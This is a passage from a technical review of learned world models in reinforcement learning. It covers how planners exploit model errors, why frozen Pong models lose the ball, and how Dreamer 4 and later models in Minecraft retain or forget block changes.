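Something similar can happen when an agent plans at each step instead of training in imagination. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) tested planners on five simulated tasks, including swinging a ball on a string and catching it in a cup. The planner often tried to bring the ball in through the bottom of the cup.

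The model predicted a collision correctly when the researchers ran it forward on ordinary sequences of actions. But the planner compared 200 candidate sequences at a time and found some for which the prediction failed. Lutter and colleagues attribute these failures to the sudden change at contact, when a slight difference in position decides whether the ball bounces.

This is an error about solidity, because the ball stays in the model throughout but passes through something it should hit. The model also received the positions and speeds directly, so it needed no memory of them. Evidently, a model can be exploitable even when it tracks its objects perfectly.

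The agent still usually caught the ball, and earned only slightly less reward than a planner using the true simulator. It replanned continually, which limits how long a planner can pursue an impossible catch. Averaging over several networks doubled the reward for one type of model. Another type failed at the task unless the researchers added noise to its inputs during training, which taught it to return to physically possible states after a small error. On a harder task, making a humanoid figure stand, every model failed. The planner found actions that the models wrongly predicted would leave the figure floating in mid-air, which is an error about dynamics.

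Average prediction error was a poor guide to reward. In the ball-and-cup task, only models with coarse time steps led to high reward, although their error was ten times that of models with finer steps. Predicting the ball's exact path after a bounce hardly matters, as long as the model doesn't let the ball go through the cup.

Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) had already reported in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that planners using video predictions on real robots could exploit inaccuracies in the model, which made the planners' performance inconsistent.

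### Short plans and fresh data

Spieler and Behnke (2026) found little sign of exploitation when they tested the planner in *Dream-MPC*. The planner starts from a learned policy, makes five slightly different versions of what the policy would do over the next 15 steps, and improves each with a single adjustment along the model's gradient. It acts on the best version and replans after every step. On Acrobot Swingup, where a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright, the returns the model predicted were close to those the agent received. They suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning are the reason.

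Two other features of the set-up, both of which the Doom agent lacked, may matter as much. The planner searches lightly, with 75 evaluations of the model per decision, while an older planner in the same comparison uses 120,000. It also stays close to a policy represented in the model's training data, because the agent's own play keeps adding to that data.

The check covered only Acrobot, where the agent averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000, so the model was accurately predicting a rather poor performance. The result is decent evidence that exploitation is avoidable. But the pendulum is always in view, so the result doesn't show whether the model would remember a hidden object.

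Fifteen steps can be too long for other models. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) examined a planner in a driving simulator and measured how well a simple probe could read a task-relevant signal from the model's imagined states. The probe's score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.71 over 15 imagined steps. Without privileged information, the planner's avoidance rate was 0%. The gradual loss of information present at the start of a rollout is closer to forgetting than anything in the ball-and-cup task. But the result comes from a single training run, and a probe scoring 0.71 can still read much of the signal, so this loss may not fully explain the planner's failure.

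False successes also still occur when agents train in imagination. In *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video model, the model shows a gripper picking up an object when the same actions fail on the real robot. A policy rewarded for such grasps learns to repeat them. The object is present in both cases, so the error is in the physics of contact. *WoVR* limits how much training relies on such rollouts and reports higher success rates in simulation and on real robots.

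### Repairing the model with preferences

Noise and short plans do not correct the faulty model. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to correct it by asking someone which of two imagined events looks more realistic. Their example is a maze in which one route takes seven steps and another takes three by going through a wall. Someone asked which route is better might choose the shortcut and so reinforce the error, but would reject it if asked which is more realistic.

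If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a sequence $\sigma$, the method treats the chance that a person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ as

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

Training then adjusts the model to fit the answers, so that it assigns realistic events a higher probability relative to unrealistic ones. Training a model from scratch this way took about a million answers to match what a model could learn from 1,000 recorded transitions. *RENEW* therefore starts from a trained model and focuses most of its questions on cases where several copies of the model make different predictions.

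With answers to 1,600 targeted questions, *RENEW* raised the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly in 10×10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of untargeted questions raised it to 93.2%. In 20×20 mazes, *RENEW* raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%.

The answers came from a program that knew the true outcomes, although the method is meant for human judges, who would make mistakes. The experiments measured prediction errors and disagreement between the copies, but did not test whether agents then made better decisions. One remaining gap in a wall could be enough to leave a model exploitable, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the term.

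These repairs concern solidity, since the maze's faults are walls that let the agent through. The paper also mentions a real accident that looks more like a failure of persistence, in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving. The Doom agent sought out a flaw in its model, but the car could have lost track of the pedestrian without doing that.

The method as tested would handle hidden objects poorly. If every copy of the model drops a box once it is behind a wall, their predictions match and *RENEW* is unlikely to generate a question about it. Each question also covers only one step, so a judge shown an empty doorway can't know that a box was there ten steps earlier. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that longer sequences may be necessary where events depend on the distant past, but they chose single steps because errors accumulate over long rollouts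 and make comparisons less informative.

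## Strong Pong agents whose models lose the ball

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a cycle in which an agent alternates between real play, retraining its model and practising inside it. This has become a common way to train agents in imagination, and researchers call it Dyna-style training, after a design Richard Sutton published in 1990. Some agents trained this way play the Atari game Pong almost perfectly. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), Lu, Xia and colleagues rebuilt five Dyna-style agents, froze their world models and tested the models separately. The ball sometimes vanished or turned round in mid-air inside the models, and new policies trained there lost heavily at real Pong.

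### Five agents and their models

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and a computer opponent moves the left. A player who lets the ball past loses the point, and the first to 21 points wins, so the agent's final score, its points minus the opponent's, lies between −21 and 21. Random play averages −20.7 and a professional human player 14.6. The five agents learn under Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an agent gets 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, to learn each game.

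All five practise on short rollouts that start from moments recorded in real play. Their models differ.

- DreamerV3 carries a recurrent latent state, part of which is a random draw, so that the model can represent several possible next frames. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, describe how it trains by redrawing each frame from this state and by predicting the reward, whether the game goes on, and the next state. Its policy reads the state and never sees a picture.
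- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *STORM*, kept most of this design but replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, which uses attention to look back over earlier steps.
- TWISTER, introduced in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), also uses a transformer. Its extra training task is to tell the true future state from false ones, given the agent's actions.
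- Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulus*, turn each frame into a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and train a separate network to predict the next frame's tokens.
- DIAMOND predicts the picture itself. It starts from random noise and cleans it up in three steps to form the next frame, guided by the last few frames and actions. Its policy sees the generated frames.

### An outside player inside the models

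Lu and colleagues examined the frozen models using a Pong player trained in the real game and unconnected to any of the five agents. The player chose each move from the model's latest frame, and the model then generated the next frame, for up to 512 steps.

The ball disappeared in the DreamerV3 example, and the player's paddle disappeared in the DIAMOND example. In the other examples, TWISTER's ball and paddle met in a way the game does not allow, Simulus's ball reversed direction for no reason, and STORM's paddle did not respond to the player's moves. The same fault could appear in several models.

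The missing ball and the missing paddle are failures of object persistence. As with the Doom fireballs, the objects vanish in full view, so a longer memory of hidden objects would not obviously help. The other examples are errors in how objects move or respond.

The rollouts looked consistent when each agent's original policy was playing. That policy had developed alongside the model and tended to stay in situations the model had learned to predict, but the outside player left those situations. Lu and colleagues judged the rollouts by eye and did not count the failures, so it is unclear how often the ball vanished in each model.

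### Training new policies in the frozen models

Lu and colleagues then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the original agent's learning method, and had it play 20 real games. The table compares each new policy's average score with the original agent's.

| Agent | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
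| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The new policies from DreamerV3's and STORM's models did no better than random play. DreamerV3 had the smallest drop, but it was already losing, so its score had less room to drop. The scores of DIAMOND's new policy varied so much between games that it must have won at least one of the 20.

Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so their results are weak evidence for how the five rank. The drop itself is harder to attribute to chance, because it also appears in other games. Of the 26 games tested, the new policy scored lower than the original agent in 23 for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of this comparison because each game would have taken about 17 days on a graphics card.

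These counts don't distinguish large drops from small ones. Simulus's score fell from 8,220 to 0 in Kangaroo, but only from 161.5 to 138.3 in Breakout, where the player has to keep a small ball in play. A human scores 30.5 in Breakout, so an agent can learn a ball game well from a frozen model.

STORM's results seem to reflect a different problem. Its new policies scored below random play in 21 of the 26 games and exactly zero in 13. A policy that had only failed to learn about a small object should do about as well as random play. But if the model ignores actions, every action earns the same reward in imagination, so training doesn't favor useful ones. In most of the tests the policy always took its top-ranked action, so it may have repeated a useless move.

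### Correction by fresh experience

The original agents may have learned to play so well with such poor models because further training corrected the models' errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber had in mind for the fireballs. If the model makes the ball bounce off a paddle that is too low, the policy misses in the real game, and the model then trains on those misses. The model only has to be accurate near what the policy currently does. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model works more as a way to generate extra practice close to the real recordings than as a simulator.

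A frozen model gets no such correction, and a policy trained from scratch encounters many situations that the finished agent no longer does.

Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by stopping the model's updates partway through training. The agent kept playing the real game and improving its policy in the model until it had trained for one and a half times the normal length. The final scores were mixed.

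| Agent | Frozen halfway | Frozen at three quarters | Frozen at the normal end | Never frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

DreamerV3 is the clearest case of a model misleading its agent. When the model stopped learning at the normal end of training, further practice left the agent at the lowest possible score. The agent would have reached 1.0 if the model had kept learning.

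The explanation also implies that freezing the model earlier should do more damage, because it has been trained on less of the game. STORM's final scores are lower the earlier its model is frozen, although Lu and colleagues call its behaviour non-monotonic. DIAMOND's scores show the opposite pattern, and Simulus did better with a frozen model than without one. Some of this may be noise, since there is only one final score per setting.

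Simulus also doesn't fit the explanation well in another respect. Its policy still reached 18.9 after 50% more training in a frozen model, while a new policy trained entirely in a frozen model reached only −11.6. Stale data can't account for that difference. More likely, a policy that already plays well stays in situations the model predicts correctly, while a new one does not. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updating explains part of the gap.

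*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) provides a better-controlled test, in a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The model receives the position and health of all 206 units directly, so it can't miss a unit because it is small on screen. On its training recordings, the model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers. In games played by a policy trained largely in imagination, the model predicted 1.79 times as many as actually fell. Because the policy earned reward for destroying towers, this error made its play look better than it was. Retraining the model on the policy's newest games reduced the ratio to 1.16.

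Kieto then froze the old and retrained models and used the same method to train the same starting policy twice in each. The starting policy won 53% of its real games from the favoured side of the map (no policy won any from the other side). It won 49.0% after training in the old model and 58.2% after training in the retrained one, a difference of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7). Only the model differed, so this is good evidence that fresh experience repairs model errors that affect what a policy learns.

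Retraining alone did not prevent the policy from collapsing, though. In earlier runs with continual updates, the policy repeatedly fell from about 30 wins in 60 games to eight or fewer, and none of Kieto's measurements inside the model tracked the decline. The collapses stopped after Kieto removed a penalty for dying and added another for moving too far from the best policy so far. Choosing that best policy required thousands of real games.

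Some agents do without the correction. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, improves its policy inside its model without interacting with the real game.

### Why a few pixels matter

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) introduced DIAMOND in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, arguing that models which compress each frame into tokens can lose small details that decide a game. They compared DIAMOND with IRIS, an earlier model of that kind. In IRIS's rollouts of the game Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and into a reward again within four frames. Only a few pixels changed, but an agent should collect rewards and avoid enemies, so these rollouts trained it both to collect and to avoid the same object.

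DIAMOND's rollouts did not have this fault, and its agent outscored IRIS in Asterix (about 3,700 to 850) and Breakout (132 to 84). Alonso and colleagues attribute the higher scores to DIAMOND's world model, since the two agents learn in similar ways. That is plausible for these games, but better images don't always produce a better agent. IRIS scored seven times as much as DIAMOND in Demon Attack.

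A model that keeps details consistent from one frame to the next can still lack a long memory. Alonso and colleagues trained a larger version of the model on the shooting game Counter-Strike. When a player walked up to a wall, the model could lose the scene and generate a new weapon or a different part of the map.

A model trained to reconstruct frames is penalized very little for omitting a small ball. If the ball covers 4 pixels of a 64×64 frame, it takes up about a thousandth of the picture, so leaving it out hardly changes the average error. Morihira and colleagues make this argument about small objects in general, and Zhang and colleagues had already reported that STORM struggled with a single small moving object, as in Pong. Under value equivalence, the model should prioritize the ball over the background, since the ball affects nearly every decision and the background affects none.

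*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem in Hollow Knight, a game with elaborate scenery. STORM redrew the scenery accurately but lost the player and the boss it was fighting. With separate descriptions of the main objects, STORM's average score rose in most Atari games, including from 18 to 21 in Pong. The paper also describes Atari as simple enough for DreamerV3 and STORM to capture its dynamics "almost perfectly". The original agents' good scores may have encouraged that view, but the results from the frozen models contradict it.

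An object's small size does not always prevent learning. *StarWM* (2026) describes tests in which DreamerV3 controlled a simulated cheetah and a walking figure at half their usual size. Against a plain background, it controlled them about as well as at full size, though the half-size figures probably covered far more of the frame than a Pong ball does.

### Giving the ball more weight in training

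Lu and colleagues' remedy adds a separate penalty for errors on the ball:

$$L = L_{\text{image}} + \lambda L_{\text{ball}} + L_{\text{other}}, \qquad L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

$B$ is the set of pixels that show the ball, $|B|$ is the number of those pixels, $y_i$ is the true value of pixel $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction. If the frame contains no ball, $L_{\text{ball}}$ is zero. $L_{\text{other}}$ covers the model's remaining tasks, such as predicting rewards. The image-segmentation program SAM2 marks the ball in the recordings after a person points it out in a few frames.

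The penalty is no smaller for a small ball, because the sum is divided by the number of ball pixels. In the example, losing the 4-pixel ball adds about 0.001 times the average squared error on its pixels to the ordinary image loss. The new term adds 0.01 times that error when $\lambda = 0.01$, which is about ten times as much as the ordinary loss adds, and about a thousand times as much when $\lambda = 1$.

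To test this, Lu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100,000 recorded steps of Pong, with and without the ball penalty, and repeated each training run three times. They then froze the models and used the same method to train new policies in each, showing the policies only generated frames. These are the policies' average scores in the real game.

| Model | Without the ball penalty | With the ball penalty |
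|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The ball also behaved better in rollouts from DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER, but showed no clear change in those from Simulus. In Simulus, Lu and colleagues applied the penalty only to the part that turns frames into tokens, while a different part predicts how the tokens change.

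STORM scored −21 at every weight. Its main fault was that the paddle did not respond properly to actions, and modelling the ball more accurately does not help an agent that can't control its paddle.

This is the closest the Pong work comes to an isolated test, because both versions in each pair had the same recordings, number of model updates and policy learning method. But the gains are fragile. Lu and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ and picked the best for each model using the same score they report. Across the four models that improved, six of the twelve combinations of model and $\lambda$ beat the version without the penalty, and the other six did worse. On a second set of recordings, the best values gained only 1.8 to 4.6 points.

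The training recordings and the learning method mattered as much, so a low score can't be blamed on the model alone. Without any ball penalty, Simulus's model produced policies that averaged −16.8 when it was trained on the first set of recordings and 1.0 when it was trained on the second. DIAMOND's original frozen model produced a policy that scored −9.6 with DIAMOND's own learning method but −19.7 with the shared method.

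The penalty trains the model both to keep the ball on the screen and to draw it in the right place after a bounce. The experiment therefore supports the claim that errors about the ball made these policies lose points, but it doesn't separate the effect of a vanished ball from that of a misplaced one. Even DIAMOND's improved model produced policies that lost slightly more points than they won.

Pong complicates matters further because the opponent's paddle also indicates where the ball is. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) notes that the Atari opponent always follows the ball, and suggests that agents learn to use its paddle as a second indicator of the ball's position. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a trained agent that easily beat the opponent but could not return the ball when the opponent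 was hidden. A policy trained in a model that loses the ball may therefore still get some information from the opponent's paddle about where the ball should be.

A vanished ball may also do harm in a different way from the vanished fireballs in Doom, which the agent gained by removing. In Pong, the agent can neither hit nor miss a missing ball, so unless the model still awards points, the policy can't learn where to move the paddle from the rest of the rollout. Lu and colleagues report the new policies' scores in the real game but not in the models, so we can't tell whether the policies exploited the errors or just learned very little. A cleaner test would restore the ball whenever a model dropped it, leave the other errors in place, and measure how much better the new policies played.

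## Dreamer 4 in Minecraft: whether changed blocks stay changed

Minecraft's landscape is made of cube-shaped blocks, and players spend most of their time breaking blocks and placing them elsewhere. A player who digs a tunnel and walls up its entrance expects the tunnel and the wall to be there an hour later. A world model of the game therefore has to preserve the player's edits as well as the original terrain. A model of Pong doesn't need to do this, because the players can't change the court.

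Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind introduced in September 2025, learned to play Minecraft inside a world model that stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that the agent then found diamonds in 0.7% of its games in the real Minecraft. The model clearly can't keep track of changed blocks for long, but it is much less clear that this is why the agent so rarely found diamonds.

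### Learning from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, including their mouse movements and key presses. It never interacted with the real game during training.

Training began with the world model, which has two parts. The tokenizer compresses each video frame into a few hundred tokens. The dynamics model, a transformer, predicts the next frame's tokens from the player's actions and the preceding frames. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in four steps, much as DIAMOND does with pixels. Its context covers 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds at the game's 20 frames a second.

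The researchers then added new outputs to the same transformer. One predicts the action a human player would take on a given task, such as mining a log, and another predicts the reward for completing it. The training data mixed ordinary play with clips in which someone completed a task. The researchers trained the frame predictions only on the ordinary play, because including the task clips would have taught the model to predict success too often.

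Finally, the policy practised in imagination, in rollouts that began from recorded moments. The transformer stayed frozen, and only the policy and the estimate of future reward changed. Training minimised

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{copy}}\right]$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$. $D^+$ contains the imagined steps that turned out at least as well as expected, and $D^-$ those that turned out worse. The first two terms make the actions in $D^+$ more likely and those in $D^-$ less likely. The last term, summed over all $N$ steps, measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{copy}}$, a frozen copy that only imitates the recordings.

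The formula doesn't account for how much better or worse a step turned out, so a block that disappears from the model affects the policy mainly by moving steps into the wrong group. Suppose a player in the model puts down a furnace, goes to fetch iron ore and returns to find bare grass where the furnace was. The player can't smelt the ore, so the steps that led back to the furnace may end up in $D^-$, although they would have been right in the real game.

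The last term keeps the policy close to ordinary human play, which the model has learned to predict. That may be why Dreamer 4's policy could improve inside a frozen model, while the Pong policies trained from scratch in frozen models did badly.

### People playing inside the models

The researchers tested the world model on its own by having a person attempt 16 tasks with a mouse and keyboard, both inside it and inside earlier models of Minecraft.

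| Model | Context window | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 s | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 1.6 s | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 s | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 s | 14 of 16 |

In Lucid, the picture became incoherent or the model did not respond to the player's actions. In the large version of Oasis, the player could place torches, fill a window with glass and open a door. But after the player had laid a few blocks of a wall, the model added large structures that nobody had built. In Dreamer 4's model, the player could build the three-by-three wall the task required.

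Most of the tasks test whether the model responds correctly to what the player is doing at that moment. Looking away from an object and back does test persistence, but only over a second or two. The 14 successes are therefore good evidence that the model handles changes while they are in view, but only weak evidence that a wall would still be there if the player came back to it after a minute.

When the start-up Decart released Oasis in 2024, players immediately noticed that it forgot things. PC Gamer's *AI-generated Minecraft unveiled, showcasing AI's unlimited ability to copy things but worse* reported that it seemed to lack object permanence and lost track of the player's actions after some time. *No Game Engine Required* lists objects that disappeared and menu items that changed for no reason. It also describes players who dug a hole directly beneath them and did not fall in, which is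 an error in physics rather than memory because the hole was still there.

Decart said that recalling details from many frames back was something to improve. It was still working on this in June 2026, when *Decart's new world model can simulate hours of photorealistic driving* (2026) described a simulated New York street that became inconsistent later in the scene. Each frame takes about 8,000 tokens, so the context window fills quickly.

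### What happens to a block after ten seconds

A block that stays in view can last indefinitely, because the model can copy it from each frame to the next. Once the player turns away, the last frame showing the block drops out of Dreamer 4's context window after 9.6 seconds. After that, the model can rely only on what such places usually look like, so a plank wall the player built in a meadow will probably be missing when the player looks back, and a tunnel may be solid stone.

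The bar along the bottom of the screen shows some of what the player is carrying, so a new frame can still show that nine planks are gone, though not where the player placed them. This record is unreliable in Dreamer 4, where inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time. In examples from *Solaris* (2026), a later Minecraft model, the item counter changes correctly as the player places blocks.

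The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that the model is far from a full copy of the game, especially because of its short memory and imprecise inventory, and they propose adding long-term memory to the model and the agent. But they don't measure how often an edit disappears. They compared versions of the model with Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which measures how far generated clips differ statistically from real ones. They computed it on clips of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, so a wall could vanish between two clips with little effect on the score.

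How much a lost edit can harm training also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Dreamer 4's discount factor is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 frames, or about 17 seconds. A reward 9.6 seconds away counts for 56% of its full value, and one a minute away for less than 3%. Forgetting can therefore distort training most when an edit leads to a reward roughly ten to thirty seconds later. A staircase that the player needs only on the way home, many minutes later, would hardly affect training even in a model with perfect memory.

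### Why diamonds were so rare

The researchers tested the finished agent in 1,000 games of the real Minecraft. Each game lasted an hour and began in a new random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item. The first column shows an agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained by imitation. The middle column shows Dreamer 4 before it practised in imagination, when it only imitated the recordings.

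| Item | Gemma 3 imitator | Dreamer 4 before imagination | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Although the world model can lose changes to blocks, practicing in it raised the agent's success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The transformer was frozen during this practice, so the agent had the same memory before and after. If the lost changes harmed the policy in some ways, the benefits of practice outweighed the harm.

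The Gemma 3 imitator never trained in a world model, and it failed even more often at the late stages. Something besides training in a world model that fails to preserve block changes must therefore make those stages hard.

The test also required less memory than ordinary play. The researchers gave the agent its tasks in a fixed order, with the number of items to collect, so it didn't have to remember how far it had got. The list included a new crafting table three times, so the agent didn't have to find its way back to an old one.

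Memory could matter in smelting. A Minecraft furnace takes ten seconds to turn one piece of ore into an ingot, which is slightly longer than the context window, and the agent needed three ingots. The agent can watch the progress if it keeps the furnace open, but it may lose track if it walks away. The success rate fell by about a third between the furnace and the first ingot.

The success rate fell much further at the end. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 290 games but found a diamond in only 7. It probably had enough time, since on average it had more than 45 minutes left after making the pickaxe, and experienced human players need about 20 minutes for the whole task. An agent that remembers less than ten seconds may forget which tunnels lead nowhere and search them again. But it may also have dug at the wrong depth, died in lava or had too few examples of diamond mining to learn from.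 The researchers don't break down the failed games by cause, so short memory is only one possible explanation.

Even if poor memory is to blame, the problem could be the policy's memory rather than the world model's. The policy is an output of the same transformer, so in the real game it also has access to only the last 9.6 seconds. Even if it had trained in a perfect copy of Minecraft, it would have no memory of tunnels it dug before then. Researchers could test this by lengthening the world model's memory, leaving the policy's unchanged and counting the diamonds the agent collects. Dreamer 4's shared transformer makes that difficult, and the published experiments don't include such a test.

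A different kind of agent has since finished the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that killed the Ender Dragon, the final boss, after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. The agents wrote 2,783 programs for Mineflayer, a library that lets a program control a player and look up nearby blocks. They could get a block's current state from the game, without needing a learned model to remember it.

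### Storing the blocks in three dimensions

A longer context window would only delay the loss of an edit. In *Beyond Pixel Histories*, Garcin, Walker and colleagues (2026) instead present PERSIST, a world model that keeps a 3D record of the blocks around the player. They trained it on 460 hours of play in Luanti, an open-source game similar to Minecraft.

For each new frame, PERSIST works in three stages.

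1. One network predicts how the player's action changes a cube of space, 48 blocks on each side, with the player at its centre.
2. A second network predicts the player's position and direction of view.
3. A fixed calculation finds which blocks lie along each line of sight, and a third network uses them to draw the frame, adding textures and lighting.

A block behind the player stays in the cube even when no recent frame shows it. The first network also continues to predict changes out of view. In one rollout, water filled an unseen cave and later flowed down onto the player. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, most memory designs store what was visible, and only a few explicitly model changes off screen.

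Garcin and colleagues had 28 people rate videos from 1 to 5. They compared PERSIST with Oasis and with WorldMem, which retrieves old frames when the player returns to a place.

| Model | Consistency over time | Overall rating | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 1.8 | 1.9 | 706 |
| WorldMem | 1.5 | 1.5 | 596 |
| PERSIST, starting from one picture | 2.5 | 2.6 | 181 |
| PERSIST, given the true blocks at the start | 2.8 | 3.0 | 116 |

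The ratings are better evidence of memory than the FVD, because the FVD again comes from 16-frame clips. But PERSIST ran in Luanti and the other models in Minecraft, so the raters were comparing different games as well as different models. The raters also consistently preferred videos of the real games to PERSIST's.

None of the scores measures only the player's own edits. Raters took off points for anything that disappeared or changed when the player returned, whether or not the player had placed it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) suggests a more direct test where the player moves an object, leaves and comes back.

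PERSIST is limited by distance instead of time. Its cube extends 24 blocks from the player in each direction and moves with the player, and anything outside it is lost. A player who stays near a wall can still find it there after a minute, but one who walks straight away from it at about four blocks a second loses it in six seconds.

The record can also be wrong inside the cube. In one 83-second rollout, a tree trunk vanished from the record after 28 seconds, and wood blocks that nobody had placed appeared at 37 seconds. Training also requires the true position of every block, which a game engine can supply but ordinary video can't. Because Garcin and colleagues did not train an agent in PERSIST, we don't know whether its better memory leads to better decisions.

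Another option is to have a conventional game engine keep the record. *全球首款 ！中国团队把游戏世界模型塞进一张5090，还开源了* (一水, 2026) describes Matrix-Game 4.0, in which an engine tracks health, possessions and progress, and the video model only draws the result, so a drawing error can't undo an edit. Like the rule-based engine in *Programmable World Model*, this engine needs written rules, which a coding agent writes.

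### What recurrent agents can remember

Earlier Dreamer agents keep the past in a recurrent state, so it isn't lost after a fixed number of steps. This design is hard to scale to varied, detailed worlds, so Dreamer 4 does not use it.

DreamerV3, the agent that did poorly at Pong, had already found diamonds with a recurrent state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human recordings. But DreamerV3 had less to remember than Dreamer 4, because it practised in the real game, received its inventory as a separate input and could craft items with simplified commands, so its success isn't evidence of a long memory.

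Memory Maze, introduced in 2022, tests memory more directly. An agent must repeatedly find coloured objects in a maze, so it does better if it remembers where it saw them. Recall to Imagine, a 2024 successor to DreamerV3, replaced the recurrent network with a state-space model, which is better at holding information over long sequences. It outscored human players in Memory Maze. Kim points out that tests of short-term prediction can miss the failures that such tasks expose.

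The maze results support the view that an agent acts better when its world model remembers more. But the policy takes the model's state as input, so a better memory helps the agent directly during play as well as making its practice more realistic, and the scores combine the two effects. The maze also stays the same throughout a game, so an agent could master it and still lose track of a wall it had built itself.

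Later work has tended to look at either the model or the policy. *On Memory* (2025) uses Memory Maze to compare ways of adding memory to a transformer world model, testing recall over increasingly long sequences. The movements follow a script, so the comparison doesn't measure decisions. *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2026) instead gives the agent's own transformer an external memory that it can update and rewrite, because a context window cuts off cues that may matter much later.

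### An open reproduction

In July 2026, a small team backed by the company Reactor released OpenDreamer, an open reproduction of Dreamer 4's world model, and described the problems it ran into. According to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), the first optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, caused random jumps in the training error. Finding a stable replacement took about 400 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips. Storing some numbers at too low a precision also made training unstable. The team had to compress all the videos in advance because decoding them during training was too slow for the chips. Its results were poor until it generated frames with a running average of the network's weights.

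None of these engineering problems concerned memory. OpenDreamer scores its rollouts by FVD, as DeepMind did. The July release left out the code that trains the policy, so outside researchers could use it to study how long an edit lasts in the model, but not yet whether an agent trained in the model plays worse when edits disappear.

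## Video models tested on changes that happen out of view

Nobody has measured how long a change lasts in Dreamer 4's model once the player looks away. Several groups have run tests of this kind on video models, which generate a scene from a picture, a text prompt and sometimes a camera path. The largest is WRBench, which Lu and colleagues (not the group behind the Pong experiments) introduced in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*. They generated 9,600 videos with 23 models. In many of the tests, the camera turns away while something is happening and then turns back, as with the cat that should have jumped onto the bed. Objects tended to reappear in the state they were in when the camera turned away.

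### How WRBench scores a hidden event

WRBench has 25 families of scenes, each with four versions of an event. In these versions, an object moves, changes in place (by folding or tipping over, for example), does both, or does neither. The prompt describes the event and the camera movement, but not how the scene should look at the end.

The checks then run in this order.

1. Did the camera move as requested? If the model accepts an exact camera path, a program recovers the path from the finished video and compares the two. If the model accepts only text, the program checks the general direction.
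2. Is the picture intact, without cuts or collapsing shapes?
3. While the target is in view, is it in the right place and the right state?
4. Did the target leave the view and return clearly enough to judge?
5. If it did, is it now where the event should have put it, and in the state the event should have produced?

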